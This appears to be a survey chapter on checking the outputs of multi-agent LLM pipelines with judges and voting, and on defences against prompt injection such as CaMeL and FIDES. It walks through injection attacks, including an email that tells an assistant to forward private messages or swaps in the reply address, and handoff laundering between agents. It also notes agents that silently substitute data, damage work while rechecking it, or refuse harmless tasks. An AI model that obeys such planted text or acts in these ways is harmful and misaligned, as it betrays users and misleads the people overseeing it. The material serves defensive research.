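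The judge that examined plans shows the danger of binding verdicts. It rejected all five plans because they didn't guarantee what a later search would find, which no plan can do. The system then fell back on answering without a plan. This happened to help, because only one of the 12 runs that followed a plan was right. In a system without a fallback, the judge would have stopped all work.

Whether a check should be able to block output depends on how often it rejects correct work. A failed compilation is almost never a false alarm, so it can block the output. A test from the user deserves nearly the same authority. A model-written test or a judge's opinion is more likely to be wrong, so it would be sensible to send the output back once and then ask another checker or a person. Advice alone is a poor alternative to blocking if nothing confirms that the agent acted on it. In Xie and colleagues'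 tests, a defence that found false claims but didn't block them gave almost no protection.

### From one agent's loop to a handoff

Luo and colleagues' rates describe a single agent that writes, tests and repairs its own work. The instructions, reminders and completion messages in Zhang and colleagues' study also involve a single agent. None of these is a gate between agents, but they are relevant to how far the next agent should trust a coding agent's report. A report that tests passed is weak evidence, especially on hard tasks, so a gate should run its own tests.

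Of these designs, the separate critic is the most like a gate at a handoff, because one model passes its finished work to another with a fresh context. The critic didn't clearly need the agent's reasoning. With the full record of the agent's work, the average gain was about 2.5 points higher on Terminal-Bench but slightly lower on SWE-bench, and raters of the visual tasks preferred the results of critics that saw only the changes. The full record also made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive. A gate can therefore start with the output and the task, as long as it has the task in its original wording. A gate given only a planner's instruction to find dates after an address would have approved the faulty log pattern.

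A gate's tests also must not change the output they check. The coding agents sometimes damaged finished work while rechecking it, as Kimi did when it published test content. A pipeline can avoid this by testing a copy and passing on the original.

Testing each step's output separately is not enough, because outputs that are correct on their own can fail when combined. Afoud and Wu describe how a version of their design, which they have not built, would handle a software fault in which timestamps lose their time zone. The repair changes two files, one that writes timestamps and one that reads them. The first check confirms that each edit applies and passes its own tests. The second runs the rest of the project's tests, and three fail because they still expect the old format. The pipeline then returns to the plan and restarts only the edits that depend on the faulty part. A final check runs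 the test from the original problem report, and a judge considers whether the change solves the problem or merely satisfies that test.

Their pilot contained a failure that only the second kind of check could have caught. The question was about an explorer of the continent where a certain man was born. The first step correctly found his birthplace in Mexico. The second step returned the name of an unrelated Italian navigator. The third step needed a region but received this name, and it answered James Cook. Every result was a real name from a retrieved paragraph and had the right type for its own step, so it passed every gate. A program that compared the second step's output (a person) with the third step's required input (a region) would have stopped the chain without a model call.

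*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same gap in a forecasting pipeline, whose later steps gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. *Maat* (2026) responds to the missing verification described in MAST by proposing deterministic checks at handoffs, such as whether required fields are present and whether names stay consistent between agents. The match between these checks and MAST's failure types is conceptual, and some of the types have little test evidence behind them.

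MAST comes from systems with several agents, but its failure shares may not hold for every pipeline. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in those systems shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of the failures, such as losing the conversation's history or repeating a step, depend on that arrangement. When each agent keeps its own context and serves a different user or company, failures appear that MAST doesn't cover. A gate may also not have access to the files needed to run the other agent's code.

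## Voting on every step when there is nothing to check against

A gate that has no source document, test or code to run can still repeat the step and compare the answers. If a model's mistakes are occasional and random, most attempts will agree on the right answer, so the gate can use agreement in place of a reference. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied this idea in MAKER, a system that completed more than a million dependent steps without an error.

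### One agent per move

MAKER's task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), earlier reasoning models that tried to solve the whole puzzle alone failed beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves. Cognizant's laboratory built MAKER with the University of Texas at Austin.

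MAKER gives each move to a new agent, which receives the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a procedure for choosing the next move. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the agent moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The agent returns its move and the resulting position, and the next agent starts from these without receiving any earlier moves.

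A program discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The paper calls these faults red flags. Roughly one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens. In one long answer, the model treated disk 2 as movable although disk 1 lay on top of it. It then found three legal moves where the procedure allows one, and repeated the same arguments until it reached the length limit. The program doesn't repair badly formatted answers, because a format error is often a sign of faulty reasoning.

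The remaining answers count as votes. Sampling continues until one answer leads every other by k votes. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly. The researchers first tested several models on random steps and found that small models without extended reasoning made about as few errors as more advanced ones. For the full run, they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which they estimated saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. With k = 3, the run needed at least three answers per move, or more than 3.1 million model calls.

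### Why a small lead is enough

Let p be the probability that a single answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers are identical. A vote that the right answer wins contains some number w of wrong answers and w + k right ones. Any particular sequence of this kind has the probability

pʷ⁺ᵏ × (1 − p)ʷ.

Swapping right and wrong throughout the sequence gives a vote that the wrong answer wins by k, with the probability

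(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ × pʷ.

Whatever w is, the winning sequence is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The odds that the right answer wins are therefore (p / (1 − p))ᵏ to 1, and its probability of winning is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

The probability of getting a whole task right is this probability raised to the power of the number of steps, as in the five-step chain. With p = 0.99 and a million steps, the results are:

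| Lead k | Wrong decisions per million steps | Chance of a task without errors | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 102 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision 99 times less likely, so raising the required lead by one vote at every step turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A billion-step task would have a 90% chance of success with a required lead of five votes (k = 5).

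The small steps matter because agents' votes count together only when their answers are identical. If each agent made 100 moves, all 100 would have to match. With p = 0.99 and the same k, the paper's cost formula gives 2.7 times the cost of one move per agent when each agent makes 100 moves, and about 23,000 times when each makes 1,000.

The researchers aimed for a 95% chance of solving the puzzle, and k = 3 was the smallest lead that met this target. The formula implies that GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was between about 0.02% and 0.36% per step.

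### The step that took 18 votes

MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most steps needed only the first few votes, and the number of undecided steps then fell steadily each round. But the errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps in the whole run. When the researchers allowed long answers, and especially when they repaired bad formatting, both votes were wrong on many more steps. Discarding long or badly formatted answers removed some, but not all, of these shared errors.

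The worst case was step 10,241, which took 18 votes. The position listed the disks on one peg from bottom to top, starting with 14 and ending with 2. Some samples mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it, which was illegal because disk 2 was on top. These samples made the same move but wrote the result in two ways, with 13 at the start of the list or at the end, so they counted as two different answers.

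That difference may have kept the run from failing. If all 18 votes went to the right answer and these two wrong ones, the right answer and the wrong move each received 8 to 10 votes. Had the wrong samples all written the position the same way, the right answer would have led by at most two votes, and voting would have had to continue. The right answer could also have lost before the 18th vote.

A rule would have settled the step without a vote. MAKER's format check confirmed that all 20 disks appeared exactly once, but not that each peg's disks got smaller towards the top. One more line of code could have rejected both wrong positions. The puzzle has known answers, which the researchers used to confirm that there were no errors, but they left out such checks to test voting. In a real pipeline, such rules should come before the vote, just as Afoud and Wu's gates come before their judges.

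### One bad step in 100,000

The formula assumes that p is the same on every step. Suppose that on one step in 100,000, the wording or the position makes a wrong answer the model's most likely output. A million-step task then contains about ten such steps. If the model gives the wrong answer 70% of the time on one of them, a vote with k = 3 is wrong 93% of the time, and a vote with k = 4 is wrong 97% of the time. Raising k makes errors on these steps more likely, and the whole task almost always fails.

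A high average accuracy does not protect against these steps, because they barely affect it. To have a 90% chance of completing a million steps, a pipeline can have at most about one such step in ten million.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general result: as a committee grows, the chance of a wrong majority falls only to the chance that something the voters have in common makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. If shared influences add noise but never push the voters below even odds, a large enough committee still finds the right answer.

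MAKER's preliminary test was too small to reliably detect rare steps on which the model prefers a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 mini answered the same 10,000 random steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. But if one step in 100,000 had this problem, a sample of 10,000 would contain none of them about 90% of the time. The full run, with no errors in 1,048,575 moves, is much better evidence. The rate of such steps was probably below three in a million for this model and this puzzle. We can infer little from this about how often a model would prefer a wrong answer in a pipeline that processes contracts or medical records, where the inputs are more varied.

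Repeated sampling may add very little when a model usually gives the same answer. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models voted on behalf of individual voters, five times for each. Claude gave the same vote all five times for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Five runs did not represent the worst-served group of voters any better than one run did. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* suggests rewording the prompt between samples, which could help when a particular wording causes the error, but not when the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

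### Different models, same mistakes

Different models still share many errors, though using several should make shared errors rarer than using one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of those questions, although neither company had disclosed any connection between the two models. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors, so better models don't necessarily make a more independent panel.

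Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions from each of three data sets. In MNLI and SNLI, they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. The reference was the majority opinion of 100 people. If n judges have an average error correlation of φ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for judges that always err together, their effective number is

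n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ).

On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise this above 2.6.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar limit with 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote could not identify which one.

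| Questions | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because a developer needs labelled questions to find out which model is best. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the vote was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. Kohli's questions include many that people disagree on, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But another test on pairs of answers, where the panel did much better overall, gave almost the same effective number, 2.0.

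Unanimity is a stronger signal than a majority, but weaker than it looks. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of the MNLI questions and were wrong on 29 of those, whereas judges with independent errors would have been wrong on practically none. A gate that passed only unanimous answers would have rejected 90% of the panel's wrong majority verdicts, but also 60% of the right ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows mathematically that unanimous approval can even be evidence against a proposal, if the agents' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

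The mix of models affects how much voting helps. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Among the most capable judges, the correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, even when they came from different companies. Of the combinations tested, a mix of these models and open-weight ones was worth the most independent votes and had the most accurate majority vote. A developer who replaces every voter with the newest model may therefore lose some of the benefit of voting.

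Agents should also vote before they read one another's answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared votes with debates among three agents and found that debate's most consistent effect was to strengthen agreement on errors. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes examining the reasoning behind competing answers instead of counting votes, so that a well-reasoned answer can win even when most agents repeat the same mistake. This requires a judge, whose errors can affect the result.

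### When a judge picks the winner

MAKER needs no judge because a program can compare moves and positions. When correct answers can be worded differently, a model often has to decide which answers are equivalent or which is best, and models tend to favour their own outputs.

A judge that gives its own answers higher scores isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares each judge's scores with reference judgments of the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a panel of outside judges for the comparison. Every judge it tested, including models whose answers seldom came first, ranked its own medical answers higher than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names offered little protection, since showing them reduced the bias by only about 8%. Removing the scoring criteria did not weaken the bias either.

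A judge's preference for its own output can extend to the output of related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that assess text about images. All of them favoured their own output, and in 9 of 12 pairings among models based on Alibaba's Qwen, the judge favoured the related model's output. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that found a preference for models of the same family even when the judge had explicit criteria.

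In *UDA* (2025), judges' self-preference bias ranged from −38% to +90% on one data set, so some judges underrated their own answers. Applying the same correction to every judge would make some of them worse. Developers can measure the bias by having several judges rank the same answers, but the outside judges may share blind spots too.

Self-preference probably matters less in a vote among samples from a single model than in a vote among different models, because the judge cannot favor one model's answers over another's. Correlated errors are the greater danger with a single model. When different models vote, a judge from a model family outside the vote is safer, and a program that compares the answers is safer still.

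### Where 3.4 errors per million comes from

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes using voting in business tasks such as checking invoices, routing customer requests and analysing contracts. Six Sigma is a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities, which the paper claims to meet.

The system splits a task into small actions and runs each one five times, using GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. A program converts the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones. If the largest group holds at least 60% of the answers, a model picks the best answer from that group. Otherwise, the system adds four answers at a time, up to 13 in total.

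The paper presents the rate of 3.4 defects per million actions as a result of its evaluation, but according to an appendix, the defect figures follow directly from the binomial formula. The formula gives the probability that more than half of n independent answers are wrong, based on the error rate of a single answer, which is 5% here. The paper doesn't report how many actions the researchers tested or how many errors they counted. To support that rate with 95% confidence, they would have needed about 880,000 actions with no errors.

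The paper's formula gives 1.0 wrong majorities per million for 13 answers at a 5% error rate, not 3.4, which is the Six Sigma threshold. The 1.0 figure applies only if every action gets 13 votes, but the system usually stops at five. Three matching answers out of five meet the 60% threshold, so if wrong answers coincide, as the formula assumes, about 1,160 wrong answers per million would pass at that stage. Elsewhere, the paper describes a 3–2 split as a reason to take more samples. Under that rule, about 30 wrong answers per million would still pass with four or five of the five votes.

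Shared errors make a much bigger difference. Patel and colleagues give an error correlation of 0.08 for different model families, far below the values in the judge studies, and a formula for its effect. With a correlation of ρ and a single-answer error rate of p, the error rate is at most

(1 − ρ) × (the rate for independent errors) + ρ × p.

The second term alone is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than a thousand times the claimed rate. Extra votes can't reduce this term. The paper also says that with 11 votes the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. By its own formula, 11 votes don't meet the standard even with no correlation, and 13 votes meet it only if the correlation is at most about 0.00005.

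Some figures look like measurements, although the paper gives few details. Running five samples in parallel took about 47% longer than running one. Votes were contested in 8% of the financial actions, 12% of the customer requests and 14% of the contract actions, and about 11% overall. Independent errors at a 5% rate would produce two or more wrong answers out of five in 2.3% of actions. The 11% rate suggests that errors cluster on difficult actions, or that the program sometimes puts equivalent answers in different groups.

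The claimed 80% cost reduction is also hard to reconstruct. Five calls to a model at a fifth of the price cost the same as one call to the expensive model, and extra samples add roughly 18% to that.

The paper's examples support a more modest use of voting. In one, five agents split 3–2 on whether a security problem was "Critical" or "High". Four more samples gave a 6–3 majority for "Critical", and the split also prompted a human review. A pipeline can use disagreement to decide where to run checks that take more work, even if agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right.

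### Steps that produce comparable answers

Voting works best on steps with a short answer in a fixed form, such as a move, a category, a date or an amount. The model also has to give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one on every input, not just on average. The next step must be able to continue from the answer alone, as MAKER's agents do from the position of the disks.

Reading Boeing's 2022 costs from a filing meets the requirement for form because five samples can each return the item, year, value and unit, and a program can compare these fields after converting "$63.1 billion" and "63,106 million" to the same unit and precision. Embeddings suit this comparison poorly because they can miss a changed figure, as with the wrong date for the fall of Rome. Voting would remove an occasional copying error, but if the layout of the table leads the model to the 2021 column,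 most samples may return $59.3 billion. Samples that read the same passage can be misled in the same way, much as Singh and Pawar's three gates kept missing the same errors.

An explanation of why costs rose is unsuitable for a direct vote because two good explanations can use different words and stress different causes, and the most common one may be a cliché such as supply chain problems. Patel and colleagues likewise exclude creative and subjective tasks from their design. A pipeline can divide the explanation into claims and vote on whether the source supports each one, but the voters then become a panel of judges with correlated errors.

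Programs fall in between, because two correct programs rarely have the same text, but a gate can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. If the samples are based on the same misreading of the task, as in the log-pattern example, their results will match but be wrong.

Planning is harder because the split into steps can itself be wrong. MAKER received its procedure in advance, and Cognizant describes its scope as the flawless execution of a known plan. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, agents also had to decide how to split multiplication problems. Some agents proposed several ways to split each problem and others voted among them, which made the votes comparable. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication has a clear structure, and even a poor split usually leads to an answer.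 If a plan for a report leaves out a necessary question, later votes on individual steps cannot reveal the gap.

For actions with outside effects, the agents should vote on the proposed action before anything runs. Otherwise, five samples could each send a payment, which would do more damage than one wrong answer. The pipeline can compare the recipient and amount in the proposed tool calls, then execute the winning call once.

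## Keeping hostile text from becoming an instruction

Voting across several model samples before sending a payment offers little protection if the invoice contains a planted instruction, because every sample is generated from the same invoice and may propose the attacker's payment. The pipeline also needs checks that block harmful actions even when the model follows a planted instruction.

An email assistant shows what such gates can do. The user asks it to read the latest emails and put the date of any proposed meeting in the calendar. One agent reads the emails, and another can use the calendar and send mail. Anyone can write to the user, so an attacker can send an email that proposes a meeting on Friday and also tells the assistant to forward private messages.

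### Why a summary is as untrusted as its source

When the reading agent summarises this email, the instruction can end up in the summary, word for word or as a remark that the sender would like some messages forwarded. Rewording can remove the phrases that a scan of retrieved passages looks for. Willison (2023) warned early on, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, that a model that reads untrusted text may produce output containing the same attack or a modified version of it. Every later output in the chain therefore needs the same suspicion as the email.

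The next agent also receives the summary from a source it normally obeys. When one agent calls another as a tool, the caller's message takes the place of a user's request. In tests published in 2025, language models carried out requests from peer agents that they refused when the same requests came from users or retrieved documents.

Even a filter that stops 99% of hostile instructions offers little protection against repeated rewording. If each new wording has an independent chance of getting through, an attacker with 100 wordings succeeds at least once with probability

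1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63.

Dehghantanha therefore advises operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* similarly concludes that a mistake or an injection can make an agent do anything its tools let it do for a user. The simplest way to protect the email assistant is to stop the calendar agent from sending email. But then the calendar agent can't send confirmations either, and many useful tasks involve both reading untrusted text and acting on it.

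### Two models and a controller

Willison's 2023 pattern uses two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and has the tools, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller, an ordinary program that sits between them, stores untrusted text under variable names and shows the privileged model only the names.

For the meeting request, the steps are:

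1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and reports only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for the meeting date in `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the calendar tool for an event on `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the date.

The sentence about forwarding messages may completely take over the quarantined model, but that model can only return text, and the text never reaches the model with the tools. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can verify that the answer is one of them before passing it on. The privileged model can thus receive a yes or no on whether the email proposes a meeting.

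Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The final answer can also deceive the user, for instance with a link that sends private data to the attacker when clicked.

The pattern can also fail when the assistant has to reply to the organiser. The quarantined model extracts the address from the email, and the attacker's text can make it return a different one. The privileged model then carries out its plan exactly, but the confirmation goes to the wrong person. If the task were to send a document, the attacker would receive it.

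### A program written before anyone reads the email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025, closes this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program in a restricted version of Python, before any model has read the email. A simplified program for the meeting might be:

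```
mail = read_latest_email()
day = ask_quarantined("Which day is the meeting?", mail, Date)
organiser = ask_quarantined("Who should get the reply?", mail, Address)
add_to_calendar("Meeting", day)
send_reply(organiser, "The meeting is in my calendar.")
```

The program contains no step that forwards messages, so the email can't cause it to forward any. A special interpreter runs the program and records how each value was derived. Here `day` and `organiser` both depend on `mail`. Every value carries tags called capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these tags as recording where the value came from and who may read it.

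Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these tags with a policy. The policy might allow a calendar event to use a date from an untrusted email, since an event in the user's own calendar does limited harm. For outgoing mail, it might require the user's approval for any recipient the user doesn't already trust. This check would stop mail to an address that the attacker had substituted.

Someone has to write and maintain these policies, and people asked to approve many actions start to approve them without looking. CaMeL was also much slower in the tests for *ToolFence* (2026) than defences that only filter text or add warnings to the prompt, partly because writing a program takes more text than choosing a tool.

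A program written in advance can't adapt to unexpected content. If the email says the date is in an attached file, a normal agent opens the file, while a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. The program may contain branches, for example to add an event only if the email proposes a meeting. The email then determines which branch runs, but it can't add a new one.

### Labels that fall to the lowest level

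*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the planning model choose its next step after each result. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for trust and one for confidentiality.

A result gets the lowest trust level among its inputs. If the assistant combines the user's request (trusted) with an email (untrusted), everything it produces from them is untrusted, even a careful summary. For confidentiality, the label lists who may read the data, and a result may go only to people on every input's list. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one email and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a summary of both may go only to Bob and Carol.

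The basic policy permits a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if no untrusted data influenced it. With an ordinary agent, this would block nearly every such action after the agent reads its first email, because the untrusted text stays in the model's context. FIDES therefore replaces a value with a variable name whenever showing the value would lower the context's label. The planner still sees trusted fields, which a system that hides every result would withhold.

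The meeting request then takes five steps:

| Step | What the planner sees |
|---|---|
| Read the emails | Variable names in place of the untrusted text |
| A quarantined model determines whether they propose a meeting | The name of a yes-or-no variable |
| Open that variable | "Yes" |
| A quarantined model extracts the event details | The name of another variable |
| Create the event from that variable | A confirmation |

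Opening the yes-or-no answer puts untrusted data into the planner's context, so a strict policy would still block the calendar entry. FIDES can make an exception because the label also records the data's type. A yes or no carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. A choice among three actions carries 1.6 bits and a date within the next year about 8.5, but a free text field has no such limit.

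However, the event's title is a free text field. If it comes from the email, it can carry the attacker's sentence into the calendar, where another agent may read it later. In the formal model by Costa and colleagues, data that a tool writes keeps the label of whatever influenced it. A real calendar would have to store that label with the event, or the text would be treated as trusted once it was saved.

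The three designs differ in how they treat the same hostile email.

| What the email does | Dual-model pattern | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the assistant to forward messages | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Supplies the attacker's address for the reply | Allowed | Blocked, or the user decides | Blocked if the policy requires a trusted recipient |
| Gives a false meeting date | Allowed | Allowed, unless the policy requires a trusted date | Allowed, unless the policy requires a trusted date |

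A policy that requires a trusted date would also stop the assistant from entering genuine meetings that people propose by email.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The attacks are instructions hidden in the data the agent reads. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, with task success averaged across the four environments.

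| Design | Successful attacks, AgentDojo's count | After manual review | Tasks solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 160 | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 20 | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policies | 23 | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 3 | 0 | 50% |

The policies stopped the remaining attacks, and hiding untrusted data let the agent finish more of its work under those policies. FIDES still solved only 50% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. On travel tasks, the ordinary agent with policies solved 73% and FIDES 41%, because the policies allowed most of the tools and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES solved 68% of the travel tasks. FIDES would probably reduce task completion less with current models.

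Even a better model couldn't recover some of the lost tasks. In several banking tasks, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks these tasks because it can't distinguish a bill the user wants to pay from one an attacker planted.

The zeros mean only that no forbidden action took place, and some hostile text still affected what the agent wrote. In their manual review, Costa and colleagues removed attacks that AgentDojo counted although a policy had blocked them, but they also removed attacks that only altered text or led to actions that the policies permit, such as certain Slack messages. They also labelled as untrusted exactly the kinds of fields that at least one AgentDojo attack uses. A developer has no list of the fields that attacks will use, and a field wrongly labelled as trusted would let an attack through.

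The AgentDojo results do not cover the yes-or-no step in the meeting example, because Costa and colleagues left fixed answer types out of those runs. They found these types unnecessary for most of the tasks.

Microsoft's Agent Framework now includes FIDES and automatically passes the labels from one tool call to the next, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

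### When one protected agent calls another

CaMeL and FIDES each protect a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed with CaMeL that a pipeline of protected agents can still fail at the handoff between agents.

Suppose the email assistant consists of an orchestrator, a mail agent and a calendar agent, each running CaMeL. The mail agent returns a result containing the attacker's text, and the orchestrator's program stores it in a variable. No planning model has read the text yet. The program then inserts the variable's contents into a message, "Add this meeting to the calendar: …", and sends it to the calendar agent. The calendar agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model reads the attacker's text and may write a program that carries it out.

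Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They reproduced it with three agents based on GPT-5.2, where text planted in a database caused an extra email. The attack changed the receiving agent's program but not those of the orchestrator or the database agent.

They also prove that the problem arises in any system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data. The proof assumes that agents call one another in a tree and that users can ask any agent to pass a tool's result on to another tool or agent. If the agent with the untrusted tool can call another agent, a user can ask it to include the data in its request to that agent. If another agent calls it, that agent can receive the data and include it in its next request. Either way, untrusted data can determine a program.

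The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every handoff into a message and a set of variables. In the example, the message is "Add a meeting on the day in the variable `day`", and the separate variable holds the date. The calendar agent's planning model reads only the message. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and values keep their tags when they move between agents.

To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attack cases with each of five models.

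| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped all but 0.2% of the attacks, or about nine of 4,745, and all nine crossed a boundary in the way described. This rate probably understates the danger because the attacks come from a benchmark for single agents, and an attacker who knew how the agents were connected would aim for the handoff. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, but this likewise shows only that it resisted these particular attacks.

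Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the drop in task success on 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most of the loss thus comes from fixing the program in advance, and a pipeline that already does this loses little more by protecting its handoffs.

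The pattern was similar on the AgentDojo tasks, though Fable 5's results are hard to interpret. It refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembles an attack. But it solved 67 of the 97 without CaMeL, so the 52 refusals must come from a run with CaMeL or from several runs combined.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking every dependency, and the current one misses some. If a program sets `day` to "Friday" when the email mentions a deadline and to "Monday" otherwise, both words come from the trusted program, but the email determines which one applies. The interpreter can fail to mark such a value as untrusted. Multi-CaMeL covers only agents arranged in a tree. Agents that share a memory or write to each other freely, as in the conversations that Xie and colleagues studied, have no single boundary at which to split the message.

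### A valid date can still be wrong

Suppose the email proposes Friday 13 March and the quarantined model returns 12 March. Each of the designs would allow the wrong date into the calendar, because the answer has the right type, carries the right label and contains no instruction. Typed outputs constrain the form of an answer and trust labels limit what the text can cause, but neither checks whether the date matches the email.

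To catch the misreading, a gate has to compare the date with the passage it came from, using the kind of provenance record that works for figures in financial reports. But if the attacker invents a meeting on 13 March and the assistant copies the date correctly, the date will pass this check and the assistant may still send the user to a meeting that doesn't exist. Only a source outside the email, such as the supposed organiser, can confirm whether the meeting is real.

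Hiding data from the planner can make accidental errors more likely to go unnoticed. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents return data for a similar machine or period when they couldn't find data for the requested one. The calling agent had written its program in advance and continued without detecting the substitution. In the meeting example, the mail agent might find no request from Alice and return the date of Bob's meeting instead. A check that the returned record names Alice would catch this, and the program can include that check from the start.

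A benchmark can also count a lucky guess as success. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted, so the planner looked only at the amounts. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description that would have justified the change. Every policy permitted this, and the benchmark counted the task as solved.

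The email assistant therefore needs both kinds of gate. A sensible order is to first restrict what the extracted value can do and then check whether it is right. The checking model should also run in quarantine, without tools, because it has to read the same email.

### Actions that go around the gate

A policy check works only on actions that pass through it. An agent that can run programs may write a file or open a network connection without making a tool call that goes through the check. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured how often this happens with controls that developers use.

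The paper lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight places to put a control. The places include a gateway between the agent and its tool servers, the harness that runs the agent, and the kernel (the core of the operating system). For the measurements, a program replayed the same 15 actions in each setup, with no language model involved. A sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, so the results don't depend on the controls' own logs.

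| Position of the control | Paths it should check, by analysis | Actions it checked in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool calls over HTTP | 1 of 15 | Only the HTTP tool calls |
| Harness permissions plus a gateway | 5 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Kernel | 13 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

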